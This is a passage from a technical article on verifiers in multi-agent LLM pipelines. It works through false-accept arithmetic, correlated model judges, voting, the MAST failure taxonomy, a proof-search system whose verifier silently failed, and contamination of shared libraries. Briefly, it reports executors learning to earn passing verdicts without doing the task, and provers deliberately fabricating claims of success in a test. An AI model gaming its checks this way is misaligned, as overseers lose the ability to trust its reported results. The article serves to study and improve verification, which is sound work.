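These error rates describe verifiers that judge each result once. An orchestrator that keeps trying until something passes will hand on more wrong results. Suppose an executor gets a subtask right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones. A single attempt has a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% chance of producing a wrong result that passes. If the executor makes independent attempts until one passes, the chance that the accepted result is wrong is

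(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 18%

If the executor can't do the subtask at all, any result the verifier accepts is a false accept, and twenty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

Wu and colleagues cite a study of older program-repair tools in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the tools search a wider range of patches led to fewer correct repairs when they accepted an early passing patch.

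If a verifier rejects correct results at random, another attempt may pass. But a test that requires a function name the agent wasn't given will reject almost every valid solution, so the orchestrator can use up its whole budget on retries or accept a wrong result that happens to pass.

False rejects penalise correct work, and false accepts can become more common during training because an executor can learn whatever earns a pass. Agents have obtained passing verdicts without doing the task. A false-accept rate measured on ordinary attempts can therefore underestimate the rate for an executor trained against the same verifier.

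### Designing for a verifier that makes mistakes

An orchestrator should keep some evidence from the executor until the work is finished. Wu and colleagues distinguish the tests that guide a repair from those held back for the final verdict. In the invoice job, agent A might check its work against 20 scans that a clerk has already transcribed, while the orchestrator holds back another 20. If A gets the results of the held-back check and tries again, those scans have become part of its guidance, and the orchestrator needs new ones for the next verdict.

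Even a held-back test is not fully independent if the executor's own model wrote it, and adding verifiers helps less when they miss the same errors. A verifier can also wrongly accept work because it relies on a value reported by the program under test, as happened in one of the false accepts that Liu and colleagues found. They recommend recomputing such values from the work itself.

The orchestrator should also test the verifier before relying on it. For A's table, it could start with a small folder of scans and a table known to be correct, then make several versions:

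- the correct table with its rows in a different order, which should pass;
- a table with one invoice missing, which should fail;
- a table with the wrong sign on a credit note, which should fail;
- an empty table, which should fail.

These cases will catch a verifier that is obviously too strict or too lenient, but a small set cannot show that errors are rare. By the formula for error-free samples, a verifier that correctly rejects 20 independent wrong tables could still have a false-accept rate of about 14%. After adding a check, the orchestrator should run the verifier on the correct versions again, because the stricter SWE-ABS tests at first rejected some valid patches.

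Liu and colleagues suggest two more tests. One is to follow the instruction exactly and see whether the result can pass, which reveals thresholds that nobody could meet. The other is to look for separate executors that agree with one another but not with the verifier. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the verifier is wrong. In one of their cases, four programs gave the same figure and the reference was still right, because the verifier's two calculations had used different definitions of an area.

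Finally, a verifier should be able to abstain, and the orchestrator should record how often it does. On Terminal-Bench, the harness pi had the highest agreement on the attempts its verifiers judged, with a kappa of 0.67. But 67 of 189 attempts received no verdict, and counting those as errors reduced its score to 0.05. An orchestrator needs both numbers to choose a verifier. Pi's verifiers might be useful if a person can review the undecided cases, but in an unattended pipeline, about a third of the work would have no verdict.

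## How verifier errors affect a whole pipeline

An orchestrator usually relies on more than one verdict. Suppose a job has n steps, each of which depends on the previous result, and one wrong step spoils the job. If an executor given correct input completes each step correctly with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, a ten-step job succeeds about 60% of the time and a hundred-step job less than 1%.

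In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of forecast with the results of a current model, GPT-6 Astra. Each job was a chain of 16 exact calculations with numbers of up to 16 digits. From an error rate of 4.9% per step, they forecast that about 45% of the chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did, a difference that chance could easily explain. But error rates varied sharply between points in a chain, so p is only an average. If errors are concentrated in a few unusually hard jobs, more jobs will succeed than pⁿ predicts.

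### Retrying until a result passes

An orchestrator can put a verifier after each step and have the executor try again until a result passes. Let b be the true-accept rate, meaning the share of correct results that the verifier accepts, and let a be the false-accept rate. An attempt is right and passes with probability pb, and is wrong but passes with probability (1 − p)a, so the accepted result is right with probability

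pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

The table applies this to a chain of ten steps with an executor that gets each step right 70% of the time.

| False-accept rate a | True-accept rate b | Accepted result is right | All ten steps are right | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | No verifier | 70% | 3% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 91.3% | 40% | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 92.1% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 99.1% | 91% | 1.6 |
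| 0.02 | 0.45 | 98.1% | 83% | 3.1 |

Cutting the false-accept rate from 0.2 to 0.02 raises ten-step success from about 40% to 91%, while eliminating false rejects instead raises it only to 44%. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is right by the true-accept rate divided by the false-accept rate. The true-accept rate is already 0.9 and cannot exceed 1, so raising it increases this ratio only slightly, whereas lowering the false-accept rate towards zero can keep increasing it. False rejects mostly lead to extra attempts.

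The formula assumes that attempts at a step are independent and equally likely to succeed, that the verifier's error rates are the same for every result, and that the orchestrator can retry without limit. Multiplying across ten steps also assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

The assumption about attempts often fails. Suppose the executor always succeeds on seven subtasks out of ten and never succeeds on the other three. Its average success rate is still 70%, but anything the verifier accepts on the three hard subtasks is a false accept, so only 70% of accepted results are right, the same as with no verifier. A limit on retries would help, because a long run of rejections suggests that the executor can't do the subtask.

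*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer to 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

### Why more attempts stop helping

Suppose the orchestrator allows N attempts and reports a failure if none of them passes. If s = pb + (1 − p)a is the chance that one attempt passes, Iyengar shows that the orchestrator delivers a correct result with probability

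(pb / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, but the first stays the same. Extra attempts therefore raise the chance that some output passes, but not the chance that a passing output is correct.

With a single attempt (N = 1), the expression equals pb, which is less than p, so a verifier reduces the number of correct results the orchestrator delivers. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering single attempts through a model judge lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter also holds back wrong patches, so it may still be worth having if a person can take over the rejected tasks.

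Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two benchmarks of short programs. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether solutions were correct. Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

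Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct solution as 1 and an unsolved task as 0, and set a penalty of between 0 and 8 for a false accept. When the penalty was above 0, the best limit on attempts was often fewer than ten, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing result is more likely to be wrong.

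Iyengar repeated part of this work with 17 models and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. At those false-accept rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, and about 3% of the strong model's.

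An orchestrator should measure its verifier's error rates again whenever it changes executors. If the verifier gives scores, moving the threshold may be enough, but a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to move. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 scoring models that Iyengar examined passed more of the wrong answers from the stronger of two executors than from the weaker one. The difference disappeared when the threshold was set separately for each executor so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

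### Repairing what a check flags

Instead of starting again, some systems try to repair a result that a check has flagged. Four rates then matter:

- c, the share of wrong results that the check catches, which equals 1 − a
- r, the share of caught errors that the repair fixes
- f, the false-reject rate
- d, the share of needless repairs that damage a correct result

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, combines them, with slightly different letters, into a new probability that a step is right:

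p′ = p(1 − fd) + (1 − p)cr

The first term covers correct results that survive the check, and the second covers errors that the system catches and fixes. Checking therefore helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfd

and does harm if the inequality runs the other way. A better executor makes harm more likely, because it leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct work to damage. Suppose c is 0.2, r is 0.75, and half of all needless repairs do damage. With p = 0.95, checking does harm once the false-reject rate exceeds about 1.6%. With p = 0.99, the limit is about 0.3%.

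Dastidar took these values of c and r from tests of Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, on 400 spreadsheet tasks. Leni recalculates each finished spreadsheet with a separate program, and a small model compares the result with the instructions. This check ran on 397 of the spreadsheets, 40 of which had errors. The check flagged eight of the 40, a catch rate of about 0.20. Leni repaired six of those eight, a repair rate of about 0.75. The check flagged none of the 357 correct spreadsheets.

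The six repairs raised Leni's score by 1.5 points, to 91.25%. The whole system scored 11 points higher than its underlying model, so most of the gain came from other parts, such as better prompts and tools. The check missed 32 of the remaining errors, and Leni failed to repair only two that it caught. Improving the catch rate could therefore add up to 8 points, while improving repairs could add at most half a point.

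Leni's maker ran these tests on its own product, and Dastidar is the company's chief executive. The samples are also small. With 8 of 40 errors caught and 6 of 8 repaired, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 10% to 35%, and the true repair rate from 40% to 93%. The formula suggests that such a check, if it never rejected correct work, would raise ten-step success at p = 0.95 only modestly, from 60% to about 65%. A check that caught 80% of errors would raise it to about 82%.

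### What reliable chains cost

An executor with a perfect verifier needs 1/p attempts per step on average. If a check costs v times as much as an attempt, n steps cost

n(1 + v) / p

and contain no errors. Zhao and colleagues compare this with a system that gets no verdicts and can only sample each step many times before choosing an answer. They prove that for some tasks such a system needs more samples per step as the chain grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its length. A perfect verifier removes that growth, because the executor learns of each error before the next step builds on it.

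With an imperfect verifier, the orchestrator can require a result to pass several checks. If the checks are independent, each one multiplies the odds that an accepted result is right by b/a. But each also rejects some correct work, so the executor needs more attempts. For t checks, the expected cost is

n(1 + tv) / (pbᵗ + (1 − p)aᵗ)

The table uses p = 0.7, b = 0.9 and a = 0.2 for ten steps, with each check using a fifth as many resources as an attempt.

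| Checks on each result | Accepted result is right | All ten steps are right | Expected cost, in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3% | 10 |
| One | 91.3% | 40% | 17.4 |
| Two | 97.9% | 81% | 24.2 |
| Three | 99.5% | 95% | 31.2 |
| One perfect check | 100% | 100% | 17.1 |

One perfect check works better than three mediocre ones and costs little more than half as much. The three also need to make independent errors, which is unlikely if they use the same model.

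### Why stacked gates fall short

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when some wrong results are more convincing than others. Suppose first that the gates accept every correct result. Each wrong result has its own probability α of passing a gate, so it passes k gates with probability αᵏ. If a share p of all results is correct, the share of correct results among those that pass every gate is

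p / (p + (1 − p)mₖ)

where mₖ is the average of αᵏ over all the wrong results. If α is the same for all of them, mₖ is simply αᵏ, and errors disappear quickly. If α varies, mₖ is larger. The first gate removes most of the errors that are easy to spot, so the second gate mainly receives the ones that are good at fooling gates.

Han's main example starts with equal numbers of correct and wrong results. The average wrong result has a 30% chance of passing a gate, and two gates' verdicts on the same wrong result have a correlation of 0.3. The table covers 1,000 wrong results and 1,000 correct ones.

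| Gate | Share of remaining errors it accepts | Errors left | Reliability | Reliability if gates were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 153 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 95 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 69% | 66 | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 74% | 49 | 95.3% | 99.8% |

After five gates, the pipeline passes about 20 times as many errors as the independence calculation predicts. The calculation is accurate for the first gate, so an orchestrator that tested only one gate would not detect the discrepancy. Even ten gates would reach only 98.2%.

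Blind spots shared by all the gates limit the pipeline's reliability. If a share u of the wrong results passes every gate, mₖ can never fall below u, and reliability can never exceed p / (p + (1 − p)u). With p = 0.5 and u = 0.1, the limit is about 91%, however many gates there are. In the invoice job, gates that all treat a credit note as an ordinary invoice would pass the same wrong amount every time.

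Adding gates can even lower reliability if the gates also reject correct results. In another of Han's examples, a gate accepts the average correct result 67% of the time and the average wrong one 30% of the time. Reliability rises to 78.7% after five gates, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. The errors that survive the first five gates are mostly ones that gates tend to accept, so the sixth gate passes 78% of them but only 76% of the remaining correct results. From then on, each gate removes a larger share of the correct results than of the errors.

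Han tested the theory only on simulated verdicts, so these figures illustrate the mechanism without estimating its size in real systems. But an orchestrator can easily measure the correlation by collecting its own executor's errors, running the verifier twice on each, and checking how often the two verdicts agree. If the correlation is high, a different kind of evidence or a different model will help more than another gate. Measuring the ceiling takes much more work, because a few verdicts aren't enough to distinguish an error that always passes from one that passes 97% of the time.

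### Running the same check again

Lu proves a more encouraging result about repeated checks. Suppose a randomised check gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every result it could receive. If the orchestrator runs it N times independently, with N odd, and takes the majority verdict, the chance of an error is at most

e^(−N/18)

With 83 runs, that is below 1%. Some primality tests meet the condition because they use new random numbers on each run and no input makes them err often.

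A model judge can be right far more than two thirds of the time on average and still fail the condition, because the condition must hold for every result. If the judge has a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong summary on each run, a majority of nine runs will accept it about 90% of the time. Lu warns that the theorem doesn't cover correlated calls to a judge.

Iyengar found both outcomes with real judges, comparing the verdict of one call with the majority of nine for eight language models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, which raised the system's success rate by 4.8 points when it had 64 candidate answers to choose from. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine calls accepted slightly more wrong answers as well as slightly more correct ones, and success hardly changed. At least six of the eight judges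 accepted a third of the wrong mathematics answers, so more calls mostly confirmed the same mistakes.

Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine judges on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was ρ = 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

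k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For these nine judges it gives 2.18. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.5 independent votes.

### Where to put the checks

An orchestrator can save on checks by running one only after every k steps and going back to the last accepted point if it fails. Longer intervals need fewer checks but lose more work when something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues derive the best interval for a perfect check whose cost is v attempts, however many steps it covers. When errors are rare, it is approximately

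√(v / (1 − p))

If 5% of steps fail and a check takes as much work as an attempt, this gives an interval of four or five steps. In tests on 16-step chains, the predicted intervals were 4, 8 and 16 steps for checks that took as much work as 1, 4 and 16 attempts, and these required the least total work of the intervals tried. The check in these tests was a program that never made errors. If the work of checking grows in proportion to the number of steps covered, checking less often saves no work, and the best interval is one step. This applies to comparing agent A's table with the scans, because each extra row means another scan to read.

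Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, ask what happens when each agent checks its input. A result is wrong if the agent makes a new error, with probability g, or if it makes no new error but its input was wrong and the check missed this. If the check catches a share h of wrong inputs, the share of wrong results settles at

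g / (g + h − gh)

If each step has a 10% chance of introducing an error (g = 0.1) and nothing is checked, 41% of results are wrong after five steps and 93% after 25. Checks that catch 60% of wrong inputs keep the share of wrong results at about 16%, even after 500 steps. This assumes that every error caught is also corrected. The share can't fall below g, because nobody checks the last agent's new errors, so the final result needs its own check.

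In this model, a check on an input is worth its price if the price is no more than

L(1 − g)μh

where L is the loss from a wrong result and μ is the chance that the input is wrong. Suppose a wrong result costs as much as 100 checks, g is 0.05 and h is 0.6. The check is worthwhile if 5% of inputs are wrong but not if only 1% are. Checks therefore belong first at handoffs that follow unreliable work.

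A check that uses few resources can also fail along with the tool it depends on, for example when the executor and its tests run on the same faulty machine. Anand and Singh simulate an orchestrator that switches to a more resource-intensive check when it sees signs of such a fault. In the best case, the error rate was 13.7%, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mix of checks using the same resources. There was no gain when the signs were uninformative or when the same check was best regardless of the signs. All of these results come from simulations, not working agents.

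Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, treat the placement of checks as a network design problem. They model a job as a set of true-or-false claims, with each check covering a few of them. They then apply density evolution, which engineers use to predict how well an error-correcting code will recover lost data. Here it predicts what share of the claims will remain unsettled in a large network when some agents and verifiers return no verdict and some messages are lost.

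Suppose the reviewers of two functions in agent B's program both time out, and the only other test runs the two functions together. A pass means both functions are correct, but a failure means at least one is faulty, and the orchestrator can't tell which. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call a group of claims that the existing checks cannot settle a certificate-stopping set. A well-chosen extra check can break up a small group, such as by testing one of the two functions with a third known to be correct. The analysis also shows whether a given budget would do more good by reducing missing verdicts or lost messages.

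This theory can help an orchestrator cope with missing verdicts. It assumes that every verdict an agent returns is correct, so it can't show how to protect a pipeline from false accepts or shared blind spots.

An orchestrator with limited money also has to choose between more attempts, more checks and a stronger model. Iyengar estimated the error rates from a small sample of tasks with known answers and used them to choose. On new tasks, the best version of this method came within 0.7 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

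### Voting instead of verifying

The orchestrator can have several agents do the same step and take the most common answer. This needs no verifier, because the orchestrator compares the answers with one another and not with a standard.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent, which received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle. Each agent returned one move and the new position.

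For each move, MAKER collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, and the correct answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

if votes are independent. Suppose each vote is right 99.9% of the time. Without voting, a million moves would contain about a thousand errors. A lead of two votes would give the whole solution about a 35% chance of being perfect, and a lead of three would give it a 99.9% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER used a lead of three and an inexpensive model, GPT-4.1 mini, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

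The tiny steps were essential because a single mistake changes an answer, so votes on longer stretches of work rarely match. If an agent made 1,000 moves at a time and got each right with probability 0.99, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct.

MAKER also used a simple form of verification. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, since long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, so some errors were correlated even on this very regular task. The filter reduced the number of such moves. One move needed 18 rounds of voting.

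Voting is a poor substitute for verification when the most common answer is wrong. In the MATH data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer among its many attempts for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. A good verifier could have found many of the correct answers that voting missed.

Correlated errors also make voting less accurate than some forecasts suggest. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that a majority of five agents, each wrong 5% of the time, is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. The calculation assumes independent errors. If the agents' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges and followed the type of distribution in Han's example, the majority would be wrong about 3.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a single agent.

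Voting can therefore replace a verifier only if the steps are small and known in advance, the orchestrator can tell when two answers are the same, and the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version that also uses voting to decide how to split the task, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open which important tasks can be split into small enough steps.

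In the invoice job, several copies of agent A could vote on each amount, because amounts can be compared exactly and random misreadings will usually differ from one another. Agent C's summaries are harder to vote on, since no two will have the same wording. And if most copies of A leave the minus sign off a credit note, adding more votes will make the wrong amount more likely to win.

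## Verification failures observed in multi-agent systems

In recorded runs of multi-agent systems, often a verdict doesn't reach the orchestrator intact or the agents don't act on it. Agents stop before they have checked anything, software records a verifier's crash as a rejection, and groups of agents abandon correct answers. Calculations about pipelines usually assume that every verdict arrives intact and is acted on.

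### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) catalogued these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which presents the widely cited Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They ran five open-source systems, each on the kind of task it was built for, and collected more than 30 trajectories per system. Two of the systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitate a software company in which agents design, write and test programs.

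Human experts read the trajectories, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, without a fixed list of errors. They noted whatever went wrong and grouped their notes until further trajectories revealed nothing new. Three of them then labelled the same trajectories independently to test whether the categories were clear. Agreement was low in the first round, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, but rose to 0.88 after they split, merged and reworded categories. Cemri and colleagues also built a model judge on OpenAI's o1 to apply the labels automatically, and its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77.

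The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. The shares below come from the October 2025 revision of the paper.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | An agent ignores explicit instructions | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent repeats steps without making progress | 15.7% |
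| | Loss of history | An agent loses track of earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | An agent doesn't recognise that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Coordination (32.3%) | Conversation reset | An agent starts the conversation again for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | No request for clarification | An agent carries on despite an ambiguity | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
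| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something relevant | 0.8% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's actions contradict its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Work stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | No agent checks the output properly | 8.2% |
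| | Incorrect verification | A check passes wrong output | 9.1% |

Of the three verification failures, only incorrect verification is always a false accept. The other two can occur without any verdict at all.

These figures come from older systems that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. The six systems whose results Cemri and colleagues report failed between 41% and 87% of their benchmark tasks. The categories are still useful, but the shares may be quite different with current models.

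### Why the shares vary

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to agents that diagnose faults in cloud software and also gives 23.5% as the share for verification. Its percentages are almost certainly MAST's own figures rather than an independent count, because all 14 match the October 2025 revision of MAST to the decimal. The agents in the study also worked alone, so it is hard to see how 1.9% of their failures could have come from ignoring another agent.

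Jha and colleagues report new data on which failures distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. No other failure mode had as large a gap. Step repetition, the most common failure, appeared in 71% of Gemini's failed runs but also in 59% of its successful ones. Part of the gap for incorrect verification follows from its definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it anyway always counts as having verified incorrectly.

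The share of failures attributed to verification depends on who labels the failures, how they label them, and which categories they use. Two diagrams in the April 2025 version of the MAST paper give different shares for verification, 21.3% and 31.4%. *Maat* (2026), which proposes scripted checks at handoffs, omits MAST's frequencies for individual failure modes because they changed between revisions. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures into 65 types, and 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub belong to types with no counterpart in MAST.

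Different systems also fail in different ways. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined three systems and found that bad task splitting caused 34% of the failures in one and none in the other two. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model and found that the most common errors were incorrect verification and ignored input. Ignored input accounts for under 2% of failures in MAST, and it can occur only when agents communicate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three other MAST modes, including loss of history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

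The share of failures attributed to verification, even if accurate, would be a poor guide to how much improving verification could help. Suppose agent A misreads an invoice amount and the gate passes the table. An annotator could record the misreading, the failed check, or both. A better gate would catch the error whatever the label, so improving verification could prevent more failures than its share suggests. But if A cannot read the scan at all, catching the error prevents a wrong report without producing a correct one.

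Measuring the gain from a fix requires changing the system and running it again. Cemri and colleagues changed the roles and structure of ChatDev, which included adding a check, and its success rose by 15.6%. They concluded that simple fixes were still not enough for reliable performance.

In *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Lu and Zhang (2027) turned the 14 failure modes into a checklist for repairing failed runs. Their system, MARS, returns to an earlier step, adds advice and lets the agents continue for a few steps. A model judge then checks for the 14 failure modes and scores the progress, and MARS uses the scores to choose which repair to pursue. With GPT-5.4-mini on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that need tools such as web search, repair raised the share of solved tasks from 35.8% to 60.0%, compared with 52.1% for the best alternative method.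 Diagnosis and repair together can therefore rescue many runs. However, MARS started only from runs that Lu and Zhang already knew had failed, and an orchestrator would first have to find those.

### A verifier that could not approve anything

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes one system in enough detail to show how its checks failed. The system searches for proofs about an open problem in coding theory. Alice exchanges bits with Bob to send him a message, while an adversary erases part of their communication. The problem is to find α*, the largest share of the communication that an adversary can erase without defeating the best possible code. Mathematicians have built a code that survives the erasure of 3/5 and proved that no code survives 2/3, but they don't know the exact value.

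Little of the relevant mathematics exists in a form that a proof checker such as Lean can use, so language models did all the checking:

1. A prover agent, which can create helpers, writes an attempt.
2. A coordinator decides whether the attempt claims to be a complete proof, without judging whether it is correct.
3. If it does, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each review it, and all three must approve.
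4. An extractor takes lemmas from the attempts and the reviews, and a second agent decides which to add to a library that later provers can search.

Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, each time with a different one of these models as the prover. The three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total. Of the 37 attempts, 12 reached the verifiers, and none received three approvals.

Ten of the 36 reviews, all from the Claude verifier, contained no judgment. In eight cases the software received no output that it could parse, and in the other two it received an error from the model's API. It stored each of these as "approved = false", the same value it stored for a real rejection. Because a single missing approval blocks an attempt, 10 of the 12 attempts could not have passed however good they were. The runs finished normally, so the operators had no sign that anything was wrong.

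If a gate requires unanimous approval and treats a verifier's error as a refusal, it can accept a correct result only when every verifier works. Treating errors as refusals keeps unchecked proofs out, and requiring unanimity protects against one lenient verifier. But if each of three verifiers independently crashes on 5% of reviews, the gate will block about 14% of correct results, even if every completed review is right. In VIVA LA VIDA, one verifier failed on 83% of its reviews.

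Xu and colleagues propose recording abstention separately from rejection and alerting the operator whenever a verifier abstains. They have not tested this change. It would make such failures visible, but the orchestrator would still need a rule for what to do next, such as running the verifier again. Ignoring abstentions would be risky because an attempt could then pass with only one model's approval.

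In three of the 12 cases, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that the GPT verifier rejected. All three attempts claimed that α* is 2/3, and Gemini's reviews described the arguments as rigorous. A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution to the open problem three times. Requiring two approvals instead of unanimity would also have blocked all three attempts.

No expert has reviewed the three attempts, so the only evidence that they were false accepts is that one model rejected what another accepted. Gemini was also the prover for 10 of the 12 attempts that reached the verifiers. Xu and colleagues never compared the ensemble with repeated reviews by a single model, so they cannot tell whether the protection came from using a different model, getting a second opinion, or not letting a model grade its own work. Different models can also share errors, as Kohli's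 nine judges did.

### Criticism stored as fact

No attempt passed, so every review criticized a rejected argument. The extractor still added lemmas to the library from reviews as well as from attempts. Of the 93 lemmas added during the three runs, 24 came from reviews.

One review corrected a prover's arithmetic by showing that an equation gives p = 4/9, not the 5/8 the prover had claimed. The library stored this correction as a lemma. The calculation is right, but the equation came from an argument the reviewer was rejecting. A later prover that finds the lemma cannot tell that it was part of a refutation, and may take 4/9 for an established result about the problem. Some other lemmas were true but trivial.

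The same thing could happen in the invoice job. Suppose a reviewer objects to a draft by writing that the total would be €91,000 if every invoice were in dollars. If the orchestrator saves only "the total is €91,000", it drops the condition and records a false total.

The extractor's rule was to keep only what the source both states and proves. This worked well on bad proofs. The extractor took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of the library's eight fabricated attempts, which provers had written under a test instruction to claim success, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. The rule failed on reviews because a reviewer often assumes something only to refute it, and a statement can follow correctly from that assumption but be worthless without it.

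Later provers saw these lemmas. Of 1,469 answers the library returned, 174 cited at least one lemma from a review, and 168 of those went to the run with GPT-5.4 as the prover. That run had no reviews of its own because none of its attempts had reached the verifiers, so it got the lemmas from the other runs through the shared library.

This does not show that the lemmas caused harm. The 26% share describes where the lemmas came from, not how many were wrong, and the 69 lemmas from proof attempts had not passed verification either. To measure harm, Xu and colleagues would have to withhold the lemmas taken from reviews and compare the resulting attempts. The study covers only one problem and 12 verification events, and the researchers have not fully established why the Claude verifier failed.

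They suggest four remedies, none of which they have tested:

- Stop taking lemmas from reviews, which is the simplest option but loses anything useful in them.
- Label each such lemma with its role, for instance "established while refuting attempt 7", and show the label whenever a prover retrieves it.
- Mark every lemma from a rejected attempt or its reviews as provisional.
- Filter out lemmas that are true but uninformative.

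The label would preserve the most information, but it would help only if provers took it into account.

### How wrong results build up in shared memory

A shared library can also fill with results that verifiers have wrongly accepted. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that repeatedly generate candidates, verify them, add the accepted ones to a library and train the next generator on that library. Its main result about errors is that a verifier with a fixed false-accept rate contaminates the library faster as discoveries become harder.

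Let M be the probability that a new candidate is correct and not yet in the store, and let U be the probability that it is wrong. The remaining candidates repeat correct results that the store already holds. With b again as the verifier's true-accept rate and a as its false-accept rate, the share of new additions that are wrong is approximately

aU / (bM + aU)

To keep this share at or below f, the false-accept rate must satisfy

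a ≤ bMf / (U(1 − f))

As the system finds the easy results, M shrinks, which lowers the highest tolerable false-accept rate. The table assumes that half of all candidates are wrong (U = 0.5) and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones.

| Chance that a candidate is correct and new | Additions that are wrong | False-accept rate needed to keep wrong additions to 10% |
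|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 0.1% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. Near the end, most of the results it adds are wrong because so few correct ones are left to find. The formula counts a wrong result each time the verifier accepts it, so removing duplicates would reduce the contamination. Contamination would also be lower if the generator produced fewer wrong candidates as it improved.

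Training on the store can make the contamination worse. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, each round of training can multiply the odds of generating a stored item, relative to an undiscovered one, by a constant factor. If that factor is 1.1, the odds grow about 117-fold after 50 rounds. The system keeps generating a false accept that gains this advantage, which can crowd out correct results it has not yet found.

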